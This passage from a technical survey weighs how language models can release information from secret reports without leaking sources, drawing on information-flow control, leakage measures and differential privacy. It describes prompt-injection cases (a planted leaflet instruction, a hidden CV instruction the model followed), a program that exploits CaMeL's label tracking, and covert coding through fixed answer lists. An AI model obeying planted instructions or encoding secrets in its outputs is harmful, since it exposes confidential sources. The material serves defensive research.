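| AURA, standard list of attributes | 14 of 53 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list adapted to each interview | 6 of 53 | 72.0% |

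The detailed instructions protected fewer speakers than the brief ones, perhaps because they covered what to preserve as well as what to change. AURA, the researchers' own system, uses Staab and colleagues' loop to find risky passages, writes several replacements for only those passages, and chooses the version that reveals least. Both AURA rows in the table use GPT-4.1. Adapting the list of attributes to each speaker cut identifications by more than half with almost no loss of information. This suggests that, for an agency, working out what could identify a particular source may matter more than further rounds of rewriting.

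AURA still lost more than a quarter of the information. That may be acceptable in a collection of interviews, but a port warning has only three or four facts, and losing an essential one makes it useless.

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that organisations share after a cyberattack. These are closer to an intelligence release, because they must describe the attacker without exposing the victim. The researchers inserted a victim's identity into five reports and asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 to remove it. The models followed whichever goal the prompt put first, privacy or usefulness, and found nearly every inserted identifier when that goal was privacy. But they had trouble telling the victim's computers from the attacker's, and did not judge which details the recipients needed. The researchers concluded that an analyst must review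 the result.

### Writing only from approved facts

In a single-pass rewrite, one model reads the secrets, decides what the rule allows and writes the release. Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Text Reduction*, separated the last two jobs. Somebody first highlights parts of a document, and a model then writes a coherent text that conveys everything highlighted and nothing else. Their model still sees the rest of the document. A stricter version for restricted text would withhold it:

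1. **Extract.** A model with access to the Secret report lists its facts one by one, including any doubts about them.
2. **Approve.** A person compares each fact with the release rule, then releases it, makes it vaguer or withholds it.
3. **Write.** A separate model call receives only the approved wording and turns it into a warning.

For Ardell, the list might look like this:

| Extracted fact | Decision | Wording the writer receives |
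|---|---|---|
| An officer met a source on 3 June | Withhold | None |
| The source works for the port authority | Withhold | None |
| Dockworkers will strike | Withhold unless the originator agrees | None |
| The terminal will probably close for about four days | Release in vaguer form | Disruption is likely at the Ardell container terminal for several days |
| The strike starts on 10 June | Release in vaguer form | The disruption starts around 10 June |
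| One person's claim, of unknown reliability | Release in vaguer form | The credibility of the reporting is undetermined |

The writing model never receives any information about the meeting, so it cannot paraphrase the meeting or mention its removal. This may not amount to a proof of safety. Caveats are harder to lose when they have their own rows. The model can still invent something, but a reviewer can check two sentences against three approved facts in a few seconds.

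The approver's job remains difficult. The extracting model has read the full report, so its wording may reveal something about the source, and the approver may need to rephrase a fact before releasing it. The approver must also check whether the rows together reveal restricted information that no single row does. If the extractor leaves out a fact that the partners need, the approver will not notice without reading the report as well.

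None of these studies tests the whole procedure against a single pass. Hughes and colleagues found that anonymising hospital records before summarising them leaked more often than a single private summary, which suggests that dividing the work is not enough by itself. Nobody in that test checked the anonymised records, so whatever the first step missed went on to the second. AURA's stages worked better, but its rewriting model still receives the original wording of the passages it replaces, so it could repeat that wording. Li and colleagues suggest that a person could instead rewrite AURA's marked passages by hand. An agency could compare the full procedure with a single pass by running both on the same reports and counting leaks, lost facts and minutes of the approver's time.

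## Whether a model's rewriting can meet a formal release rule

A language model can take part in a release in three ways. Ordinary code can extract the permitted facts and give the model nothing else from the source text. The model can read the whole source text but choose its answers only from a fixed list. Or it can read all of it and write freely, with an instruction to convey only permitted facts. Tighter limits on what the model can read or write make it possible to prove more about what it releases.

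### Secrecy for random outputs

The definitions in the salary example compared single results, such as 40 and 50. A language model can write two different warnings from the same report, so a difference between two runs proves nothing, and the definition has to compare probabilities instead. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the system releases the text y when the source text is x. Noninterference then requires:

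> for all source texts x and x′ and every output y: P(y | x) = P(y | x′)

Let f(x) be the information that the rule allows out, as with an escape hatch. To permit that release, we require the equation to hold only when f(x) = f(x′).

Suppose a model turns the Ardell report into a clean warning 999 times in 1,000, but the other time begins the warning with "According to a port official". If the Corvanian service had learned the same facts from an intercepted call, the model would never use that opening. The permitted facts are the same in both cases, but the probability of the opening is 0.001 in one and 0 in the other, so the system fails the condition.

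### Giving the model only the permitted facts

Let f be a program that extracts the permitted facts, p some public data, such as a map of the port, and r the random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens. The model M receives only these, so its output is M(f(x), p, r). Assume that p is the same whatever the source text contains, and that r is independent of it. The proof takes three steps:

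1. Take any two source texts x and x′ with f(x) = f(x′), and call the shared value v.
2. The output is M(v, p, r) in both cases.
3. Since r has the same distribution in both cases, so does the output. Therefore P(y | x) = P(y | x′) for every y.

The proof holds for any M, even one that is careless or under an attacker's control. M might print a guess that a port official supplied the information. But it would print the same guess just as often if the information had come from an intercepted call, so the reader would learn nothing about the true source.

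The other assumptions can fail. If a search program reads the Secret report to decide which public documents to fetch, the choice of p can reveal something about x. If the service has trained the model on its Secret files, M depends on them. The proof also does not cover the system's response time, which may vary with the source text.

Most of the difficulty now lies in writing f. For a database, f can be a list of permitted columns. But the Ardell report is prose. A program that extracts its last date would correctly find 10 June, but if the officer had ended the report with the date of the next meeting with the source, the same program would release that date instead.

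A second language model could extract the facts, but then f would depend on everything in the report, including anything the extractor wrongly let through. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that act on untrusted text. A model may propose a value, but trusted code must put it into a standard form, validate it and release it to one named field. The value can be a time interval or an item from a short list, but not a free-text explanation.

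At Ardell, such code could require a date within the next 90 days, but it could not distinguish the start of the strike from the next meeting. A person who approves each extracted fact could make that distinction, and would then be part of f. The proof would show that the writing model reveals nothing beyond the wording that person approved, but not that the approval was right.

### Regenerating an answer without the secret

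Ordinary label tracking marks an answer Secret if the model's input included any Secret document, even an irrelevant one. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to lower such labels:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The system removes the documents above some lower label and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
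3. If the answer is almost as likely, within a set tolerance, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents.
4. The system returns the new answer with the lower label and discards the original.

The returned text depends only on documents at or below its label. A mistake in the second step, or a planted instruction in a removed document, can make the answer worse but cannot put a secret into it. In 20 test conversations where a lower label was possible, the smaller of two Llama 2 models found it in 17 and the larger in 19. The labels in that test marked information as trusted or untrusted, but the method works the same way for secrecy.

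However, the choice of label depends on the secret. Suppose an official in a partner government asks, for each day in June, whether the Ardell terminal will be open. For most days the Secret report doesn't change the answer, so the official gets an unclassified answer. For 10 to 13 June the report does change it, so the label stays Secret and the official gets nothing. The official can then infer the dates of the closure from the missing answers.

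The service can prevent this by fixing the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the system can then skip the search and fetch only documents at or below that label. That amounts to filtering, which cannot produce the Ardell warning.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The service could instead let the model read the Secret report and choose one of several prepared answers, such as "no disruption expected", "disruption likely this week" and "disruption likely this month". Software would reject any other output. Constrained decoding, for example, can enforce this by blocking any token that would lead outside the prepared answers.

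A list of n answers limits each release to log₂ n bits but does not control what those bits reveal. With six suspects at Ardell, a list of six answers is enough to identify the source. An attacker who controls the model could use the answers as a code. Even without a code, a model might choose "likely" slightly more often when the information comes from a person than from an intercepted call. Two reports with the same permitted facts would then have different output probabilities, and the system would fail the formal condition.

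Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that can use such lists, mainly to protect agents from prompt injection. It separates two models. The planner decides which tools to use, while an isolated model reads risky text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to put the meeting in the calendar:

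1. The system stores the untrusted emails in a variable. The planner sees the variable's name but not its contents.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether the emails contain a meeting request and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
3. If the answer is "true", the isolated model extracts the details into another variable.
4. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

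FIDES adds the type of each answer to its security label. A true-or-false value ranks lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text, because each type can carry more information than the one before. An organisation can therefore write a policy that releases a true-or-false answer from a Secret document but blocks free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. But the tested version did not use constrained decoding, and it hid data in variables based on whether the data was untrusted, not whether it was secret. The experiment is good evidence that FIDES stops outsiders from hijacking an agent, but it did not test whether a fixed list protects a secret.

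Google DeepMind's CaMeL also separates the models, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes. Its planner writes a program, and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can give a secret a public label. A program like this one exploits the flaw:

```
tmp := true
rich := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
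if rich then send_email("rich!")
```

If the secret balance exceeds the threshold, the third line makes `tmp` false and secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public. Otherwise, `tmp` stays true and public, and the fourth line makes `rich` false but leaves it public. The value of `rich` therefore always reveals whether the balance exceeds the threshold, and the interpreter lets the email out.

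### What the LLMbda calculus proves

LLMbda, the small programming language behind Garby and colleagues' proof of probabilistic noninterference, is designed to rule out such mistakes. Its interpreter blocks any program that would change a public conversation based on a secret. The main theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the program runs.

The theorem requires slightly less than equal probabilities because a secret may affect whether a program finishes. The two output distributions must be compatible, meaning that one could make them equal by letting some of the unfinished runs finish. Suppose a program prints "open" with probability 0.9 for one secret and 0.8 for another, and otherwise never finishes. These distributions are compatible. If the program instead printed "closed" with probability 0.2 for the second secret, the distributions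 would be incompatible, because a single distribution would need at least 0.9 for "open" and 0.2 for "closed", which add up to more than 1. For programs that always finish, the theorem requires equal distributions.

LLMbda also has an `endorse` command, which lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that no use of `endorse` can reveal a secret. A downgrader needs a command that makes secret data public, and Garby and colleagues point out that the same theorem would cover it with the roles of secrecy and trust reversed. The theorem would then show that releasing secrets never makes untrusted data count as trusted, but it would not limit which secrets the program releases.

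If a program never declassifies anything, LLMbda can therefore guarantee that the Secret report does not influence a public answer, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It gives no such guarantee for the step that releases the Ardell warning. Garby and colleagues also show how to restrict `endorse` to values from a fixed list, and a downgrader could use the same technique. They leave a formal proof of the resulting limit to future work.

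### Why "convey only permitted facts" has no theorem

Checking free writing against the formal condition requires deciding whether any two reports contain the same permitted facts. In the Ardell report, the terminal will "probably" close; in another report, the source might be certain that it will. The release rule allows "the likely disruption and its timing". Competent reviewers could disagree about whether that includes the source's confidence, and the formal definition does not settle it. If confidence is included, the two reports may lead to different warnings. If not, the model must be as likely to produce any given warning from one report as from the other.

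What a text conveys also depends on what the reader already knows, as with the date of 10 June. No agreed formal semantics determines everything a text conveys to different readers.

A theorem about free writing therefore has to assume that the model or some other judge understood the text correctly. FLOWSEAL's theorem, for example, excludes cases where the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. *Permit*, which controls how a model uses restricted information while it writes, reports a measurement instead, with leakage of 0 to 2.5 per cent.

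Even a model that judged meaning perfectly could fail the formal condition. In Holtzman and West's experiment, a secret word influenced stories that never mentioned it. Likewise, the wording of an Ardell warning could vary slightly with the kind of source, even if no reader could find anything in it beyond the permitted facts.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strict a goal for language models, because any word in the input may slightly affect any later word. Its method estimates how strongly each passage influences the output by measuring how small changes to the model's numerical representation of that passage shift its next-token probabilities. The paper proves that the estimate bounds the flow of information under certain conditions, but only for small changes around one particular input, and replacing a human source with an intercepted call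 would be a much larger change.

A strong influence is not always a leak either. The date of 10 June should strongly influence the Ardell warning, but the words "port authority" should not. Štorek and colleagues can pass the influential passages to another language model, which decides whether the flow is acceptable, so the final decision again depends on a model's judgement.

### A planted instruction as a failure of robustness

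If the model follows the instruction in the union leaflet to state where the information came from, someone outside the service has influenced what it releases. Robust declassification is meant to prevent this.

The four-run test shows the failure. Take two reports with the same permitted facts, one from a port official and one from an intercepted call, and attach either a harmless leaflet or the one with the instruction:

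| Leaflet | Report from a port official | Report from an intercepted call |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "Disruption is likely from 10 June." | "Disruption is likely from 10 June." |
| With the instruction | "According to a port official, disruption is likely from 10 June." | "According to an intercepted call, disruption is likely from 10 June." |

With the harmless leaflet, the reader cannot tell the reports apart. The instruction lets the reader tell them apart, so the attacker who wrote it learns more than one who only reads the warnings. With a language model, each cell would hold a distribution of warnings, and the instruction would only have to make the source more likely to appear in a warning.

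If ordinary code extracts the permitted facts and ignores the leaflet, the instruction never reaches the model. If the code reads the leaflet, an attacker might get it to release a false date, but the writing model could not reveal more than the code passed on. If the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, the instruction can change its choice, for example by assigning one answer to each possible source. A model that writes freely could name the source directly.

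FIDES can block actions that depend on untrusted data, which Costa and colleagues describe as a form of robust declassification. If the policy at Ardell required only that the decision to send a warning be trusted, the planner could send a summary that the isolated model wrote under the leaflet's influence. A policy that also required the text to be trusted would block that summary, but it could block honest warnings too, because the source's own statement also comes from outside the service.

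Someone would therefore have to endorse the text before release. In Zhang's Agent libOS, permission to send sensitive information does not make untrusted information trusted, so approving the recipient does not count as endorsing the text.

### The case for a partial guarantee

*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) argues that a complete release policy is hard to express and even harder to prove, so it is reasonable to enforce its most important parts. If a system is robust, its designers need only check that it releases the right information when nobody interferes, rather than consider every possible attack.

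Robustness would help a service that wanted to use a language model, because the service could test the model on ordinary reports and have some reason to expect similar disclosures from a report with a hostile leaflet attached. Without robustness, a good result on ordinary reports would be little evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

Costa and colleagues make a similar argument for explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces. This property restricts direct copying of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the system's choice of actions. If FIDES emailed a partner only when a Secret report predicted a strike, the partner could learn about the strike from the email's arrival, even if the message was blank. They say that preventing such leaks would in effect require a system to stop taking publicly visible actions once it had read a secret. Web browsers and TaintDroid,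 a system that tracks private data on phones, enforce the weaker property because it prevents many practical leaks without making the software useless.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit. When FIDES lets a short answer through, a reviewer may not be able to tell from that run whether the answer was an intended release or a leak in the same form. Their own language makes each exception an explicit command, so a reviewer at least knows which commands to check.

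A partial guarantee is most convincing when the main danger is an outsider hijacking the system, but a downgrader can also make mistakes with no attacker involved. A model that writes "According to a port official" in one warning in 1,000, with or without the leaflet, can satisfy robust declassification and still expose the source.

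## Measuring how much a released text gives away

A model that exposes the Ardell source in one warning in 1,000 fails noninterference, just as a model that names the source in every warning does. The field of quantitative information flow measures the size of such a failure as leakage, which is how much better an observer can guess a secret after seeing the release.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, treats a releaser as a channel from secrets to outputs. The channel is a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each cell gives the probability that the row's secret produces the column's output. A conventional program always produces the same output from a given secret, so each row has one cell at 100 per cent, while a language model spreads the probability over many outputs.

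### Four possible countries

Suppose the Corvanian service wants to publish a version of the Ardell report that hides which country the port is in. Readers know that it is one of four, all equally likely. Countries A and B are on the coast, while C and D have only river ports. The model should write "a coastal state" or "an inland state", but in 1 per cent of runs it names the country:

| Country | "A coastal state" | "An inland state" | The country's name |
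|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0 | 1% |
| B | 99% | 0 | 1% |
| C | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| D | 0 | 99% | 1% |

The last column combines four outputs, one for each name.

The oldest measure of leakage uses Shannon entropy. If the secret x has probability p(x), its entropy in bits is:

> H = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) explains that Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to find the secret. Shannon leakage is the average fall in entropy after the release. Four equally likely countries have an entropy of 2 bits. "A coastal state" leaves two countries, or 1 bit, so it leaks 1 bit. Naming the country leaks both bits. If the release names the country 1% of the time and leaks 1 bit the rest of the time, the average leakage is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2, or 1.01 bits.

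### An attacker with one guess

Smith objected that Shannon leakage can badly understate the danger from an attacker who needs only one correct guess. He compared two programs that process a random secret number. With a 64-bit secret, they work like this:

- The first program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1.
- The second program always prints the last nine bits.

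The first program gives away the entire secret one time in eight, while after the second runs, an attacker still has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Yet the second looks slightly worse when measured by Shannon leakage, with 9 bits compared to about 8.2 for the first.

Smith therefore proposed min-entropy leakage. Let V be the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before the release, and V′ the average chance afterwards. Then:

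> min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V′ / V)

By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes a similar distinction between Shannon's measure, which suits a channel that somebody uses many times, and min-entropy leakage, which suits an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs.

Measuring leakage by a single guess can also be the wrong test. Smith's third program always prints everything except the last three bits, and it also leaks about 61 bits. An attacker who can guess several times would prefer the third program, because eight guesses are enough to find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the attacker might prefer the first, because its output shows whether a guess is safe.

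### Counting what the attacker gains

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made the attacker's aim part of the measure. A gain function g(w, x) states how much the attacker gains from guess w when the secret is x. The attacker chooses the guess with the highest expected gain:

> V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

Gain-function leakage compares this value before and after the release. The gain function can reward a guess that is nearly right, a guess at part of the secret, or success within several tries, and it can penalise mistakes.

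Suppose a newspaper gains 1 by correctly naming the port's country, loses 1 by naming the wrong one, and gains nothing by staying silent. Before the release, a guess has an expected value of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so the editor stays silent. The ordinary release, "a coastal state", raises that value only to zero, so the newspaper still gains nothing on average. Under this measure, the newspaper gains only from the rare releases in which the model names the country, and these raise its average gain from 0 to 0.01.

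The ratio V′ / V is undefined when V is 0. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also study the difference, V′ − V, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. In their example, a database holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program reveals one user's password. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The ratio is 1,024 in both cases, or 10 bits of leakage, but the difference is almost 0 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

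### Readers with different knowledge

Leakage also depends on what the reader already knows. If a reader is 90 per cent sure that the port is in country A and thinks the other three countries equally likely, revealing whether the country is coastal leaks only about 0.05 bits by Smith's measure. A service rarely knows what its readers know, so it may prefer to measure capacity, the maximum leakage across all possible starting beliefs.

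A channel's capacity for min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest probabilities in each column. For the four countries, counting each name as its own column, the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 4 × 0.01, or 2.02, which gives 1.01 bits.

This number is also an upper limit on gain-function leakage for every starting belief and every gain function whose values are never negative. The limit doesn't cover the newspaper example, because the penalty for mistakes is a negative gain. Alvim and colleagues extend the limit to secrets that the releaser never processed but that are correlated with those it did, which matters for the aggregation problem. If the service can give only one of two fixed answers, the answer can at most double an investigator's average chance of identifying the source, even if the investigator knows that only six people had heard about 10 June.

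### Averages and rare disclosures

All the leakage figures in bits so far are averages over the possible outputs. Min-entropy leakage can still be high when disclosures are rare, if the secret was hard to guess. A program that prints a 64-bit key in 1 per cent of runs and otherwise prints nothing useful leaks about 57 bits. But rare disclosures barely affect the measure when the attacker started with a short list. Suppose a model names the Ardell source in one warning in 1,000 and reveals nothing about the source in the others. With six equally likely suspects, the average chance of a correct guess rises from 16.67 to 16.75 per cent, a leakage of 0.007 bits. An evaluator who saw only that figure might well approve the model.

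Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each output separately. For an output y, the leakage is:

> ℓ(y) = log₂ of the largest value of P(x | y) / P(x) over all secrets x

*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, which divides the largest probability of y for any secret by the overall probability of y. "A coastal state" raises the probability of country A from 1/4 to 1/2, so it leaks 1 bit. The country's name raises it from 1/4 to 1, so it leaks 2 bits.

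| Measure | Model that never names the country | Model that names it in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 1 bit | 1.01 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 1.01 bits |
| Min-entropy capacity | 1 bit | 1.01 bits |
| Largest leakage from one output | 1 bit | 2 bits |

A service that cannot tolerate a single exposure needs the measure in the last row. But the largest leakage alone can also mislead, because it treats a one-in-a-million disclosure the same as one that happens every day. Smith made this objection to an earlier worst-case measure, which rated a password checker as badly as a program that prints the password, because a lucky guess reveals the whole password.

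Saeidian and colleagues therefore define a guarantee that the leakage stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The flawed model satisfies it with ε = 1 bit and δ = 0.01. The service must decide whether a 1 per cent chance of a larger leak is acceptable.

The guarantee can fail if somebody edits the output, even if the editor hasn't seen the secret. Suppose an editor replaces the name of country A with "a coastal state" but leaves the other names alone. "A coastal state" is now slightly more likely to mean A than B, so it leaks 1.007 bits instead of 1. The guarantee allows leakage above 1 bit in only 1 per cent of runs, but this phrase appears in almost half of them. Saeidian and colleagues offer a stricter version that still holds after such editing.

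### Limits from the size of the output

Any channel with n possible outputs can leak at most log₂ n bits per query, because no column of its matrix can contain a probability above 1. A fixed list of ten answers can therefore leak at most about 3.3 bits per query.

For free text, the limit is too high to be useful. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so a 200-token summary can carry about 3,300 bits. Two tokens could in principle give every person on Earth a different code. The limit is the same for a careful 200-token summary as for a copy of the Secret report's first 200 tokens.

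A form falls between these extremes. If a warning can contain only one of 50 ports, one of the next 90 days and one of five durations, there are 22,500 possible warnings, so each can reveal at most about 14.5 bits. That is enough to encode a source's identity, but a hijacked model would have to hide the code in the port, date or duration, where someone might notice a false value.

### Repeated queries

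If each answer leaks at most ℓ bits, an attacker needs at least H / ℓ answers to learn a secret of H bits, according to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025). Identifying one of six suspects takes 2.6 bits, so an attacker who learns at most half a bit per answer needs at least six answers. The real number may be much larger, because several answers can reveal the same information.

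Smith illustrates the difference with two kinds of question about a secret number. "Is it 500?" and "Is it at most 500?" each have a capacity of 1 bit. Twenty questions of the first kind can distinguish only 21 cases, while 20 well-chosen questions of the second kind can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million. A limit on each answer is therefore not enough to predict how quickly a series of answers will expose the secret, so the service has to examine which questions readers can ask.

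A language model adds another risk because a reader can repeat a question and get a different text. The model that names the country in 1 per cent of runs has a 63 per cent chance of naming it at least once in 100 independent runs. The service could reduce this risk by storing its first answer and repeating it, although a reader could still reword the question. It should also return only the finished text, because *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that showing a model's reasoning or token scores added about half a bit of leakage per query.

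### Tracing influence inside the model

Nobody can fill in the channel table for free text, because it would need a column for every possible summary. GIF, the method of Štorek and colleagues that estimates how strongly each passage of the input affects the output, avoids the table by looking inside the model. The letters stand for Geometric Information Flow. It works in four steps:

1. The model turns every input token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. GIF considers small random changes, U, to the embeddings of one passage and keeps the rest of the input fixed.
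2. It calculates how these changes would shift the probabilities of the next token, Y.
3. It replaces the model with a simpler channel that behaves almost identically for very small changes.
4. It calculates how much information that simpler channel carries from U to Y.

If τ is the variance of the random changes and the matrix M records how strongly each direction of change shifts the probabilities, the result is:

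> GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix. A computer-checked proof shows that the Shannon leakage from U to Y is at most this value plus an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero. Calculating M exactly is too slow for large models, so the software estimates the total influence from a few random samples.

In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the model did so. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. These figures depend on the chosen τ, so they are useful for ranking the passages but are not comparable with the 1 bit in the country example.

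Štorek and colleagues tested this ranking on records of six models working as agents. They scored each run by how many of the 50 most influential tokens belonged to a planted instruction or to private data, then checked whether rule-breaking runs scored higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen rule-breaking run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall and depends on how common rule-breaking runs are.

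| Test | Danger | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosure of private data | 0.75 | 0.44 |

GIF was clearly weaker at detecting disclosures, although an older method based on the model's attention scores reached only 0.57 on AgentDAM. Private data often legitimately influences an answer, which probably makes the harmful cases harder to separate. The test also used labels marking the private tokens, and a service would have to supply these itself.

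GIF may be more useful for choosing what to show a model that decides on release. In a second experiment, the software highlighted up to three influential passages and gave them, with the user's task and the proposed action, to a judging model that answered "allow" or "deny". The judges scored between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high as the same models did when reading the whole record, and the smallest judge improved most. With one highlighted passage, the judges used 63 to 73 per cent fewer tokens on the prompt-injection tests. The reduction was only about 20 per cent on the privacy test, because those records contained less irrelevant text. At Ardell, the judge might receive the draft warning with "port authority" highlighted as a passage that influenced it.

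### Why a local proof does not cover a summary

The proof concerns tiny changes to one passage, while an attacker wants to distinguish quite different secrets. Suppose a model almost always writes "coastal" for countries A and B and "inland" for C and D. A tiny change to the embedding of any of the four names still produces the same word, so GIF measures almost no flow, even though the word rules out half the countries. Even a model that named the country with near certainty could score close to zero, because a tiny change would hardly affect the probabilities.

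The theorem also covers only the next token. A summary can spread a clue over 200 tokens. Once the model has written a revealing word, later tokens may depend more on that word than on the source text.

Readers can easily infer too much from a low score. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, an agent rewrote private notes as a public comment that included a neighbour's name but not a home address. GIF assigned the address zero flow. That score is good evidence that the agent did not copy the address, but a different address might still have changed the comment's wording.

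### Estimates from attacks

If a releaser has only a few possible outputs, evaluators can also estimate leakage by running it many times on known secrets and filling in the channel table from the results. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) mentions a tool called leakiEst that estimates min-entropy leakage from such trials. This method fails for free text. If 1,000 summaries are all different, each appears with only one secret, so evaluators would wrongly conclude from the table that every summary reveals its secret completely.

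A simpler test is to plant secrets in the text. For example, evaluators put an invented source called Tarrin into 1,000 reports and count how many of the released versions contain the name. This catches copying but misses a release that replaces the name with an identifying description, such as "the port's longest-serving pilot".

A trained attacker can catch some of those clues. Evaluators produce many releases from reports that differ only in the secret, train a model on some of them to guess the secret, and test it on the rest. If blind guessing succeeds with probability V and the attacker with probability a, the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂ (a / V), apart from sampling error. For example, the 79 per cent success rate in Holtzman and West's story test implies a leakage of at least 0.66 bits. Fairoze and colleagues' decoders succeeded 82 per cent of the time with four-digit numbers,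 which implies a leakage of at least 13 of a possible 13.3 bits if all 10,000 numbers were equally likely.

These are lower bounds because a better attacker might extract more from the same text. Fairoze and colleagues' decoders failed on two models at that length, but those models' answers may still have contained traces of the numbers. The tests also cover only the secrets the evaluators thought to vary. Testing with an attacker trained to identify the country would not show whether the summary also exposed the source. And tests can miss rare disclosures. A model that names the country in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of not naming it in 300 test runs.

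## Generating text with differential privacy

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on leakage before any text is generated, whereas test attacks give only a lower limit. A differentially private program adds enough randomness that no single record can change its output much. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for database statistics, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

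### What epsilon and delta limit

Let D and D′ be two collections of records that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set of outputs O:

> Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Noninterference for random outputs required the two probabilities to be equal. Here they may differ by a factor of e^ε, plus δ. If δ is zero, e^ε is also the most by which any output can change a reader's odds that the record was in the collection, as Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, explains. For a reader who starts with even odds, the limits are:

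| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails. A program that published a whole record with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. With δ at 0.001, the guarantee would therefore permit a model that exposes the Ardell source in one warning in 1,000. Designers usually choose a much smaller δ, such as one in a million.

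Differential privacy appeals to releasers because nobody has to decide which words are sensitive. A detector of patients' names would miss the tornado that blew away a trailer, but the randomness protects everything in the record, including that detail. The guarantee still holds if someone who has not seen the records later edits the text.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

One way to apply the definition is to protect the training data, so that anyone can safely use the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, repeats four steps:

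1. Software picks a random batch of training texts. For each text, it calculates a gradient, which is the set of small changes to the model's weights that would help the model predict that text.
2. It shrinks ("clips") any gradient above a fixed size, so that no text can have an unusually large effect.
3. It averages the gradients and adds random noise.
4. It changes the weights accordingly.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a training run of 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model answered 11 per cent of questions correctly in a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a non-private Gemma model of the same size and 6 per cent for the much older GPT-2. Google says the model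 performs about as well overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

An agency could instead take a public model and add the noise only while fine-tuning it on its own reports. The VaultGemma paper objects that this leaves the original training data unprotected, but that matters little if that data was already public and only the agency's reports are secret.

### Combining predictions from many documents

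Private prediction leaves the model's weights alone and adds the randomness while the model writes. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, describe a method that works like this:

1. The software divides the sensitive documents into separate batches of about 250.
2. It prompts the model once for each document in a batch, asking for a similar text.
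3. For each prompt, the model gives every possible next token a score. The software clips the scores to a fixed range and averages them across the batch.
4. It draws one token at random, favouring those with high average scores, adds the token to every prompt and repeats the process.
5. Whenever a prompt without any sensitive document would give nearly the same probabilities, the software uses that prompt's prediction instead. The resulting token adds nothing to the privacy cost.

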